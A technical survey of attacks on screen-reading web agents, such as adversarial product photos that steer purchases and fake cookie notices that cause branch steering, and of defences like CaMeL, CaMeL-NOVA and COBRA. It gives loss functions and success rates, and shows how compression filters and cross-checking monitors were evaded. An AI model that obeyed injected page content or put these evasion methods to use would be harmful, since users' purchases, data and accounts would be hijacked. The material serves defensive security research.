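Because the agent's software keeps only the command from the model's answer, an attacker who optimises the whole answer spends most of the effort on words that have no effect. Han and colleagues used automated program analysis to trace which parts of an answer reach the browser command. The loss covers only the tokens at those positions, $a_1$ to $a_K$:

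$$L_{\text{action}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\left(y^{a_j} \mid y^{<a_j},\, I,\, q\right)$$

This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the attack's success rate from 70.4 percent to 91.9 percent. The search converged after an average of 441 rounds, whereas with the whole answer as the target it had not converged when it reached its limit of 1,500.

### The main result, and the pages behind it

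The experiments cover 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 are on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and Care.com. The other 540 are in a sandbox shop from the VisualWebArena benchmark. After each page loaded, Han and colleagues replaced one picture on it in their own browser. They did not upload any altered images to the public sites.

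The experiment included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, and in which it chose a product other than the attacker's. An attack succeeded if it changed that choice and the agent clicked on the attacker's product in the browser. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Agent | EIA, adapted | Wu and colleagues, adapted | Chameleon, adapted | WebMirage |
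|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, list from page code | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| Average | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

The gap between 91.9 and 17.4 percent exaggerates WebMirage's advantage, because Han and colleagues had to give the older attacks a new goal. They reduced EIA to a written instruction in the product's description, without its usual invisible field or control over the page's code. Chameleon had to target a fixed label instead of its original target, a web address that stays the same on every page. The low figures show that these methods are bad at making an agent choose a product, but are little evidence of how well they do what their designers intended.

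SeeAct clicked on the attacker's listing in 90.0 percent of cases and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9 percent. Of the 265 runs that failed after the click, 90.6 percent failed because of pop-ups, login requirements or loading errors. The image attracted clicks in only 1.8 to 3.0 percent of cases when its product was irrelevant to the request, so the attack mainly changes which suitable product the agent chooses.

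The 91.9 percent figure comes from page renderings used in training. An attacker on a real site would face new ones, so the results on unseen renderings matter more. The next table gives averages over the five models that Han and colleagues ran in SeeAct.

| Type of site | WebMirage, seen renderings | WebMirage, unseen renderings | Chameleon, unseen renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 93.8% | 91.0% | 5.9% |
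| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The attack loses only a few points on new pages. In a harder test, the researchers used shopping pages with four suitable products and changed both the neighbouring products and the position of the attacker's image. With the largest changes in position, the attack still succeeded 80.0 percent of the time. Rewording the user's request reduced success from 94.1 to 89.8 percent on average.

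The size of the photo matters more. The attack succeeded 97.4 percent of the time when the photo filled 10 percent of the screenshot, and 62.8 percent when it filled 2 percent. The small photos in home services listings may partly explain the lower rates there. Requests for home services also often concern facts that a photo does not show, such as a babysitter's experience.

### Models the attacker did not prepare for

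WebMirage images succeeded 81.2 to 93.5 percent of the time on newer versions of the model used to make them and on models built from similar parts, but 4.5 to 23.8 percent of the time on models with a different architecture. The images made the attacker's command more likely on every model in that second group, but usually not by enough to change what the agent clicked.

All the models in these experiments are open, and most are small or old. The six main ones include LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. Han and colleagues also left out agents that answer with screen coordinates instead of labels, as Anthropic's and Google's screen-control tools do. Their results show that an attacker can reliably redirect an agent that chooses among labelled elements and is built on a known open model, but not that the same is true of current commercial agents.

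### Drawing the model's attention to one product

Seip and Hein's *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (PRAC) covers agents that answer with coordinates. A product's coordinates depend on its place in the grid, so they present the same difficulty as changing labels. PRAC avoids this problem by not specifying an answer.

The attack works on the model's attention weights. As a language model writes each token, it computes weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the result. In a vision-language model, the input includes small pieces of the screenshot. PRAC changes the product photo so that the pieces showing it receive a larger share of the weight:

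$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|\,|S|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{s \in S} \log \frac{A_s(t, P)}{A_s(t, V)}\right]$$

$V$ is the set of all pieces of the screenshot, and $P$ is the set of pieces that show the attacker's photo. $A_s(t, P)$ is the total weight that attention unit $s$ gives to the photo while the model writes token $t$. $T$ is the set of tokens that depend most on the picture, and $S$ is the set of attention units that do. The average is over grid positions and competing products. If all the visual attention went to the attacker's photo, the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm would be zero, its maximum.

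Seip and Hein tested 40 altered product photos in a mock clothing shop that displays five products at a time. The budget $\epsilon$ for the alterations was 8 steps out of 255, half of WebMirage's. Across four open models and several styles of instructions, agents selected the attacker's product 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent when its photo was unaltered, about the rate expected by chance. The photo's share of the visual attention rose from 6.4 to 21.2 percent.

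A more conventional approach, optimising for a written justification of the attacker's product, achieved 61.1 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for a visible request on the photo to choose the product and 31.1 percent for Chameleon.

The mock shop favored the attacker because it showed no prices and every product met the user's request. On a mock booking site with eight listings, which also showed prices and ratings, the average success rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 11.2 percent without an attack. Success under attack ranged from 25.5 percent on GLM-4.6V to 89.4 percent on Qwen3-VL. Extra attention to one photo appears to influence the agent less when it has other reasons to choose, though the smaller photo on this site may also have reduced the effect.

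On three of the four fine-tuned models that Seip and Hein tested, PRAC's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of its rate on the original model. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94.4 to 57.8 percent when the agent explained its reasoning and from 80.8 to 35.0 percent when the agent only gave an action. Images optimised on three open models together had almost no effect on two small commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite selected the product 25.0 percent of the time, against 21.0 percent without an attack, and GPT-5.4-nano selected it slightly less often than without an attack.

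An attacker may do better against commercial models by changing what a product appears to be. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied agents asked to choose the cheapest product. Their attack, PriceBlind, optimizes an expensive product's photo both to get the agent's click and to resemble photos of cheap goods to the model's vision encoder. With pixel values changed by up to 8 steps out of 255, images made on two open models led GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the expensive product 35 to 41 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. However, these commercial models are old, the agents made a single choice between two products, and the attacker knew the page's layout.

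In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public image encoders to attack newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a shopping demonstration, a user asked which of three luxury watches to buy, and the model recommended the attacker's watch. Their largest tests tried to make models misidentify people and to get images past nudity filters, with success rates between 22 and 100 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that attacks that change what an image appears to show transfer between models more easily than attacks that make a model follow an exact command. A seller may not need an exact command, since an agent that mistakes a watch for a better one will click on it anyway.

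### Compression, noise and other defences

A marketplace could try to remove perturbations from the photos that sellers upload. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where much of a perturbation lies. Blurring and random noise can also disrupt it. Han and colleagues tested such filters against WebMirage, along with three existing defences for web agents. WebSentinel looks for injected instructions in a page's text, Consistency Check compares the agent's reading of each image with an independent caption, and WebGuard estimates the risk of an action before the agent takes it.

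| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75% | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | 100% | 91.9% |

The three agent defences barely help. One checks for malicious instructions, but the page contains none. Another checks for false captions, which the photo need not cause. The third checks for risky actions, and clicking on a product in a shop is not one. Adding strong noise halves the attack's success rate, but the agent then fails at more than 40 percent of the tasks it could do before.

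Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. At every step, the agent's software gives each page element a new random six-character label, so the attacker cannot train on the labels in advance. On shopping tasks, attack success fell from 93.8 to 11.7 percent, but so did accuracy without an attack, from 100 to 15.9 percent. The models could hardly use the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the drop in attack success reflects real protection. Training models to handle random labels might restore their accuracy, but an attacker could then optimise against the retrained models.

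The same filter can work much better against one attack than another. Adding noise of up to 8 steps reduced Chameleon's success rate on one social media site from 60.8 to 11.8 percent in Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, though it visibly spoiled the photos. Noise reduced WebMirage's success rate by only about 10 percentage points.

These tests also leave out an attacker who prepares for the filter, so they may overstate how well it works. In Seip and Hein's compression experiment, PRAC succeeded 87.2 percent of the time on average across the four models with one standard set of instructions. After JPEG compression at 75 percent quality, its success rate fell to 22.6 percent, close to the 20.8 percent for unaltered photos. From those results alone, a shop might conclude that compressing every upload solves the problem.

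Seip and Hein then added an approximation of JPEG compression to the optimisation, to make the changes more likely to survive it. After real compression at the same quality, success rose to 41.3 percent. On Qwen3-VL it rose from 21.6 to 53.3 percent. The adapted attack recovered 18.7 of the 64.6 points that compression had removed, so compression still helped, but much less than the first test suggested. A seller can easily adapt an attack this way, because anyone can upload a photo to a shop and download it again to see how the shop processed it.

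Instructions to the model also offered little protection. Seip and Hein told the agents which sources of instructions to trust and, in a separate test, asked them to reflect on their choice. The largest effect was on Qwen3-VL, where reflection reduced the attack's success rate from 93.3 to 66.6 percent. Neither method lowered the rate by more than about 13 points for the other three models.

### What permissions can limit when the click is allowed

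Least privilege blocks actions that a task does not need, but a shopping task needs a purchase. A policy could restrict the agent to one shop, one order, a maximum price and the user's own address. A rule limiting which sites the browser may contact would stop EIA in its original form, because its script sends the stolen data to an outside site. The same rule would stop Chameleon from opening the attacker's web address. It would not stop WebMirage or PRAC, which lead the agent to send an ordinary order to the right shop.

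A policy can still limit the damage, depending on how much of the user's request a program can check. One request in Han and colleagues' tests was for a brightly coloured guitar that was not too expensive. A program can enforce a price limit once the user or a trusted component has set one. With a limit of $200, the attacker could sell an overpriced guitar for $199 but not for $499. Checking the colour may require looking at the photo, using the same component that the attacker can deceive.

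Qian and Kang tested such a check. Without it, PriceBlind made an agent built on an open model choose the expensive product 82 percent of the time. This fell to 12 percent when a separate component verified the price condition before the agent acted, but the check also lowered accuracy without an attack from 96 to 88 percent. They warn that an attacker could target the software that reads prices from the screen. A checker that took the price from the shop's order data would avoid that risk, since a product photo cannot change the data.

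A price check has no effect when the attacker's product meets every condition, as all the products in Seip and Hein's clothing shop did. Developers could instead restrict the data each component receives. One component could make a shortlist using only names, prices and ratings, and a model with access to the photos could then judge only the features that require them. A photo could still influence the final choice, but not the shortlist. Sellers can also reword product descriptions to attract agents. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences (2025)* combines this with altered photos, under a rule that the descriptions contain no false information. A permission system has no obvious way to distinguish such a description from good advertising.

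Asking the user to confirm the order helps less than it would with a strange command. The user sees a real product that fits the request, at its true price, and would notice something wrong only by comparing it with the alternatives, which is the work they gave to the agent. A confirmation screen could show a few cheaper or better-rated products next to the chosen one, if a component that the photo cannot influence selects them.

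If the user names an exact product and seller, a program can check the order against both and block any other purchase. The more of the choice the user leaves to the agent, the more an altered photo can influence the purchase without breaking a rule. Agents that write their plan before looking at the screen are open to a related attack called branch steering, in which a manipulated screen is misread by the perception model and the agent follows a harmful path that the plan already allows.

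## Planning without seeing the screen: CaMeL and CaMeL-NOVA

In nearly all the attacks so far, the model that chose the agent's next action also read what the attacker put on the screen. Developers can give those two jobs to separate models. One writes a complete plan from the user's request before any untrusted content arrives, and the other reads the untrusted content but cannot act on it. Researchers first built this design for agents that work with text.

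### CaMeL: a planner, a reader and a tag on every value

Simon Willison proposed the split in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

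The planner receives only that request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it. For the two extraction steps, the program calls the reader, a second model with no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the reader's answers in variables that the planner never sees.

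Suppose an attacker has added the instruction "delete all the user's files" to the notes. The instruction may mislead the reader, but the reader can only return a name and an address, and no line of the program deletes anything.

The attacker could still make the reader return a different address, and the program would send the document to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address counts as untrusted because it came from the notes. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. A policy for email might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and ask the user about any others.

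The split and the tags protect different things. Let $u$ be the user's request, $P$ the program that the planner writes from it, and $v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}$ the values that the tools and the reader have returned so far. The agent's next action is

$$a_t = P(v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}), \qquad P = \text{Planner}(u)$$

An attacker may influence the values but not $P$. This gives control-flow integrity, the guarantee that the agent takes only actions written in the trusted plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows. Data-flow integrity is the guarantee that untrusted content cannot push the plan's values and choices outside what the user authorised. This second guarantee depends on the tags and on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

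Tags can miss the influence of data that only decides which branch of the plan runs. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the plan branches on the reader's answer and sends out 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Both numbers come from the plan, so neither inherits a tag from the private notes, yet whoever receives the number learns the answer. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a similar leak in which a secret number sets how many times a loop fetches a web page, so anyone with the site's access logs can learn the number by counting the visits.

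The guarantee also fails if untrusted text reaches a planner as part of its request. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent queried the database, and a second put a summary of the result into its instructions to a third, which could send messages. The third agent's planner treated the summary as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. On a benchmark of connected agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels.

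### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated bank, travel service, office and Slack workspace. The benchmark plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return, then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both.

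According to Tallam and Miller, the first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67 percent of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a later rerun in which CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30 percent) when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The researchers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

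*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. The attacker can write text that the agent will read and can see whether an attack succeeds, but knows neither the model's weights nor the defence in use. A language model rewrites the malicious text over six rounds to make more attacks succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five target models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks.

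Some of this loss is inherent in the design. If a user writes "do everything on my to-do list", the planner cannot know what to put in the plan, because the list is untrusted content. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests of an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 43.3 percent when the user specified everything.

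### FIDES, Progent and seL4

Other systems restrict text agents at different points. FIDES, a system built at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one action at a time but keeps untrusted results in variables so that the planner doesn't see them. It labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and blocks consequential actions when the labels break a policy. With suitable policies it stopped every AgentDojo attack, but some attacks succeeded when the researchers switched the policy checks off. Progent checks the arguments of each tool call against a policy for the task. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against it 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Progent lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points, but on a more open-ended benchmark GPT-4o-mini's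 rate fell from 46.7 to 6.7 percent.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) restricts only which tools an agent can call. It enforces these limits with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. seL4's developers have mathematically proved that certain configurations enforce the permissions they are given, but Alhindi's prototype is not one of those configurations. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, giving the agent only the tools each task needed cut attack success from 48 to 7 percent. Every attack that still worked used a tool the user's task also needed. About half used the payment tool to send money to the attacker, because permission to use that tool did not restrict who could be paid. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent can all check the recipient.

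### A plan for a screen the planner cannot see

All these checks rely on tools having clear names and arguments. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to screen agents as CaMeL-NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"). The reader is now a perception model that processes screenshots and the page's code. The planner still writes the whole plan in advance and never sees the screen.

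Suppose the user asks for a library's opening hours. A simplified, invented plan might look like this:

```
screen = describe("What is open, and does anything cover it?")

if verify(screen, "A cookie notice covers the page"):
    spot = find("the button that accepts the cookie notice")
    click(spot)
    screen = describe("What is open now?")

if verify(screen, "The library's home page is open"):
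    spot = find("the link to the opening hours")
    click(spot)
else:
    type_in_address_bar("library.example/hours")

screen = describe("What does this page show?")
if verify(screen, "The page lists opening hours"):
    finish()
else:
    give_up()
```

The plan has three steps: observe, verify and act. First, the perception model describes the screen, and the interpreter stores the description in a variable. A language model with a fixed prompt then compares the description with the planner's guess, and the interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch. After that, the perception model finds the coordinates of a button or link, and the plan clicks there.

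If the page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, that text may end up in `screen`, but it cannot make the agent follow it, because the plan has no line that sends email.

### Why screens need larger plans

A calendar tool returns a list of events in a known format, so a planner can handle the result in a few lines. A planner that cannot see the screen does not know whether a browser is open, a pop-up covers the page or a click will work, so it has to write a branch for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues compared 242 AgentDojo plans with 886 screen-task plans from each of two versions of their system. One version gave the planner only general instructions. The other, CaMeL-NOVA, gave it instructions to observe, verify and act, along with standard routines such as closing cookie notices.

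| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screens, general instructions | Screens, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of untrusted content | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt, but they are still useful. CaMeL-NOVA succeeded at least once in three attempts on 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent with general instructions.

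The last row of the table shows that an average CaMeL-NOVA plan has 24 branches that depend on a model's reading of the screen. The fallbacks that make the agent usable therefore also give an attacker more places to influence it.

### How much usefulness remains

Foerster and colleagues measured CaMeL-NOVA's usefulness on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice, GIMP and other desktop programs, and report that it retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. To get that figure, they first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with a limit of 15 steps, and it solved 109 of the 339 tasks that a script can score. They then gave only those 109 tasks to CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the perception model. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them (56.9 percent) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4 percent) on the first attempt.

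The 57 percent figure therefore compares five attempts with the defence to one attempt without it, which favours CaMeL-NOVA. The comparison is also unfavourable to CaMeL-NOVA in one way, because Claude scored 100 percent only because the researchers selected tasks it had solved. It would probably fail some of them on a second try.

| Perception model and tasks | First attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
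|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks it had solved alone | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B, 76 tasks it had solved alone | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 60 tasks it had solved alone | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 tasks | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not tested |

The reported improvement of up to 19 percent for small open models is a relative gain. UI-TARS scored 24.4 percent alone and 29.0 percent with CaMeL-NOVA. But the higher score is the best of three attempts, and both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default. On the tasks that a script can score, UI-TARS solved 60 alone and 51 on its first attempt with CaMeL-NOVA.

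A best-of-five score is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. On OSWorld, a scoring script does this, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same computer. A real user has no such script, and a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file. Software could check the results from the screen, but an attacker could try to deceive that software too. The first-attempt score is the better guide for an agent that acts once on a real account.

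Better planners should improve results, since the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of perception model. Across three perception models tested on the same 60 tasks, the best-of-five scores differed by only 3.3 percentage points. Nine planners tested on 17 tasks completed between 4 and 12 of them, and GPT-5 did best. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so these results probably understate what CaMeL-NOVA could do with a current planner.

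The overhead is modest unless the planner runs at every step. On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The researchers allowed up to five attempts per task with the defences but do not say how many the undefended agent had, so the overhead for a single attempt could be smaller. The commercial models cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents per task. This excludes the cost of running UI-TARS, which the researchers ran on their own machines.

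FIDES calls its planner again before each action, with the full history. A version adapted to screens used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07. It solved 20 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 25 for CaMeL-NOVA. To make this version work, the researchers had to give the planner the yes-or-no results of its checks. Unlimited checks could eventually reveal everything on the screen to the planner, so they also capped the number of calls.

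### What the guarantee covers

Control-flow integrity does not depend on the perception model resisting an attack, so it holds whether the attacker uses a readable instruction, hidden text or altered pixels. Aichberger and colleagues' image patch, for example, makes a model write a malicious program. CaMeL-NOVA would store that program in a variable as a description of the screen. The program could run only if the plan already contained a step that typed the description into a terminal or otherwise executed it.

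The plan exists before the agent acts, so software can also check it first. For text agents, Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a model of all its possible paths and check rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planner has to revise the plan before any tool runs.

The guarantee is weaker for clicks than for named tools. In the library plan, control-flow integrity ensures that the agent clicks the location that `find` returns, but the perception model supplies that location, so the agent can follow its plan exactly and still open the wrong site.

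CaMeL's tags do not solve this problem because every coordinate comes from an untrusted screen. A policy based on whether coordinates are trusted would either block every click or allow them all and give no protection. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out and treated their system as a worst case for this kind of design.

### Branch steering with a fake cookie notice

In terms of the formula above, a branch-steering attacker leaves the plan $P$ unchanged and uses the perception model's false answers to lead the agent down a harmful path that $P$ already contains.

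Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two such attacks, both in a browser. They assume an attacker who can place content on part of a page, for example by buying an advertisement, but cannot reach the planner. They also assume the attacker knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan. They present this as a worst case, and in practice an attacker may need to know much less. Separate plans for the same task had very few complete paths in common, so the whole plan is hard to predict. But almost any web-browsing plan will include a step for closing a cookie notice, because the planner's standing instructions recommend it.

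The first attack puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan requires the location of the button that accepts cookies, the perception model returns a position in the advertisement. The agent clicks there, which opens the attacker's website. The attacker does not optimise a loss function, and the attack succeeds if the agent reaches that site.

Without a defence, the attack worked every time when the plan's cookie routine was close to the standard one. It could fail when the plan searched specifically for a button, since a simple image advertisement contains no real button. The plan also looks for a cookie notice whichever page the agent has reached, so the attacker can place the fake notice on a later page the agent is likely to visit.

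The researchers tried to catch the false answers with two cross-checks. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 compares the perception model's answer with the page's underlying code. In the second, GPT-5 also checks the answer against the screenshot. If either model suspects an attack, the agent stops.

A check of the page code can identify a simple image advertisement because the surrounding code contains the label "Advertisement". But some advertising formats let the advertiser supply code as well as a picture. In those formats, the attacker's code makes the agent's list of page elements show a cookie notice instead of the advertisement label. The page-code check then finds nothing suspicious, so detection depends on whether the screenshot check can distinguish the fake cookie notice from a real one.

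| | Check against page code | Check with the screenshot added |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tested | Image advertisement | Advertisement with its own code |
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, all programs | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, Chrome only | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Ten runs per attack are too few for a precise rate. In some of the unflagged runs with the image advertisement, the attack may also have failed by itself because the agent found no button. Stricter checks would be a problem because false alarms stop the user's task, and the models already raised some, mostly by mistaking real cookie notices for fake ones. The false-alarm counts cover up to five attempts at each task.

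The checks also cost more than the plan they protect. With both the plan and the checks, the agent used about 6.6 times as many tokens as an undefended one, and the 17 tasks cost $18.37 instead of $5.40.

### A perturbed advertisement that both checks accepted

The second attack uses an adversarial perturbation. The user wants to browse the natural products section of a website about medicines. The attacker controls an advertising banner at the top of the page and has the weights of the perception model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They want the model to return the position of a link to one particular drug and falsely explain that the drug is a natural product. A pharmaceutical company might use this attack to bring more agents to its product page.

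The objective resembles the one in *AgentHijack*. The attacker changes only the pixels in the banner to lower the loss on a chosen answer. Here that answer contains the false explanation and the coordinates, and the model writes it in response to the plan's search instruction. The researchers also added a little random noise to the screenshot during optimisation, which makes the pattern less fragile.

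The researchers started with a white banner and did not state a perturbation budget. The finished banner looks like random noise, so a person would probably notice it but would find no instruction in it.

Both checks accepted the model's answer, although the researchers had set them to favor security even if that caused many false alarms. The model had pointed to a real link outside the banner, with a plausible reason for clicking it. A position inside the banner would have been an obvious reason to reject the answer.

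The result weakens one argument for cross-checking. The researchers chose checkers from different companies because an image altered to fool one model often fails to fool another, at least when it has to produce an exact output. In this attack, the image only had to fool UI-TARS, because the other models then accepted UI-TARS's explanation.

The experiment shows that an image can get past these cross-checks, but not how often attackers could manage it. It used one banner on one page with one model, and Foerster and colleagues report no number of trials or success rate. They optimised the banner with the model's own gradients, so the result does not show that an attacker could do the same to a closed perception model. They also did not test whether the banner still works when it moves on the screen or when the plan's search is worded differently. In *AgentHijack*, small changes in position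 defeated a patch.

### How much harm a steered plan can do

The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. Foerster and colleagues note that a single false answer from the perception model can send the agent to another website or make its task fail. Stealing money is harder, because the user must have asked for a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must cause at least two false answers, one about the recipient and one about the button that confirms the transfer. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something private and sends something out.

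This ranking works best when harmful actions take several steps. If one click can delete a file or place an order, and that button is on the screen, one wrong coordinate could be enough to cause harm. The agent may also read more untrusted content after it reaches the attacker's site, and the attacker can try to steer it again at every later branch that depends on that content.

Both cross-checks have the same weakness as the perception model because they assess a click by how the page and its code appear. ceLLMate and COBRA (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026) instead check what the click sends to a server. Foerster and colleagues consider such checks well suited to browsers but hard to extend to desktop programs, where a click may change a file without sending any request.

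## Limiting what each step may send: COBRA

COBRA lets the agent click, then checks the request that the click sends to the website against limits the planner wrote before the agent saw any page. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues presented it in October 2026 in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*.

### From clicks to requests

COBRA builds on ceLLMate, the request checker by Meng and colleagues. ceLLMate identifies what a request does by using a site map, a list that pairs request patterns with operations. A map for Amazon, for example, distinguishes viewing the cart, changing it and placing an order. Policies written in advance then allow an operation, forbid it, or allow it on a condition, such as a total of at most $50.

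A language model that sees only the user's request picks the policies for the task, and the user confirms them. In tests on retail, travel and code-sharing sites, three models each picked exactly the right set for at least 94 percent of the tasks in every category. Some of the errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed.

To test the worst case, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that imitated a completely hijacked agent on the code-sharing site GitLab, with actions such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The user's task only required reading and writing issues, which are reports about a project, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. It made page navigation 7 to 15 percent slower.

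Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate also stops branch steering, because it never interprets an action by how the page looks. This holds when the harmful action needs a permission that the task lacks. But ceLLMate grants permissions for the whole task, so if a task may involve either a payment or a message, the agent can do both throughout, and a false screen could make it pay when it should only send a message.

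### Limits for each branch

COBRA ties permissions to the branches of the plan to protect data-flow integrity, which covers more than the choice of branch. An agent that correctly decides to make a payment but sends it to an account named in a stranger's message still violates data-flow integrity.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill if it is at most $100, and otherwise to ask the supplier for an explanation. (This example is invented.) COBRA would handle it in these steps:

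1. The planner writes a program from the user's request and any site descriptions the user has approved. One branch pays the bill and the other sends a message.
2. Ordinary code parses the program and records its branches, the variable that each one depends on, and any destinations it names.
3. The planner's model, which still has not seen a page, adds limits to each branch. The payment branch may pay only the supplier, and only up to $100. The message branch may not pay anyone.
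4. The agent starts work. The perception model reads the bill and must return a number or report that it cannot see one.
5. The interpreter uses that number to choose a branch, and a proxy, a program that all web requests pass through, enforces the branch's limits.

If an attacker makes a $400 bill look like an $80 one, the agent takes the payment branch, but the proxy blocks the payment if the request contains the real amount. If the attacker makes an $80 bill look like a $400 one, the supplier gets an unnecessary message, which the user had authorised for bills of that size.

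Limits accumulate when one branch is inside another. If the payment branch contains another branch that restricts payment to the user's saved account, a request in the inner branch must meet both sets of limits. When the agent leaves a branch, COBRA restores the limits of the surrounding one, so permission to pay does not carry over into later steps. A missing value or one of the wrong type cannot widen a permission.

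The planner also has to identify which values matter. If the user asks the agent to dispatch an order but gives no address, and no source the user trusts can supply one, COBRA prompts the user for the address before it starts and treats the answer as part of the request. Text on a page cannot trigger such a question later.

### A comment and a deploy key

COBRA's proxy limits which sites the agent may contact. It can also limit the operations on a site and the values in their fields, but only if the site has a map that the user has approved. COBRA stores a fingerprint of the approved map and asks for approval again if the map changes.

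In one GitLab example, the user asks for a comment on an issue. An injected instruction tries to make the agent add a deploy key, which would give the attacker access to the project's code. Both operations use the same site:

| Request | Limit by host | Limit by operation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post a comment | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a deploy key | Allowed | Blocked |
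| Send data to the attacker's site | Blocked | Blocked |

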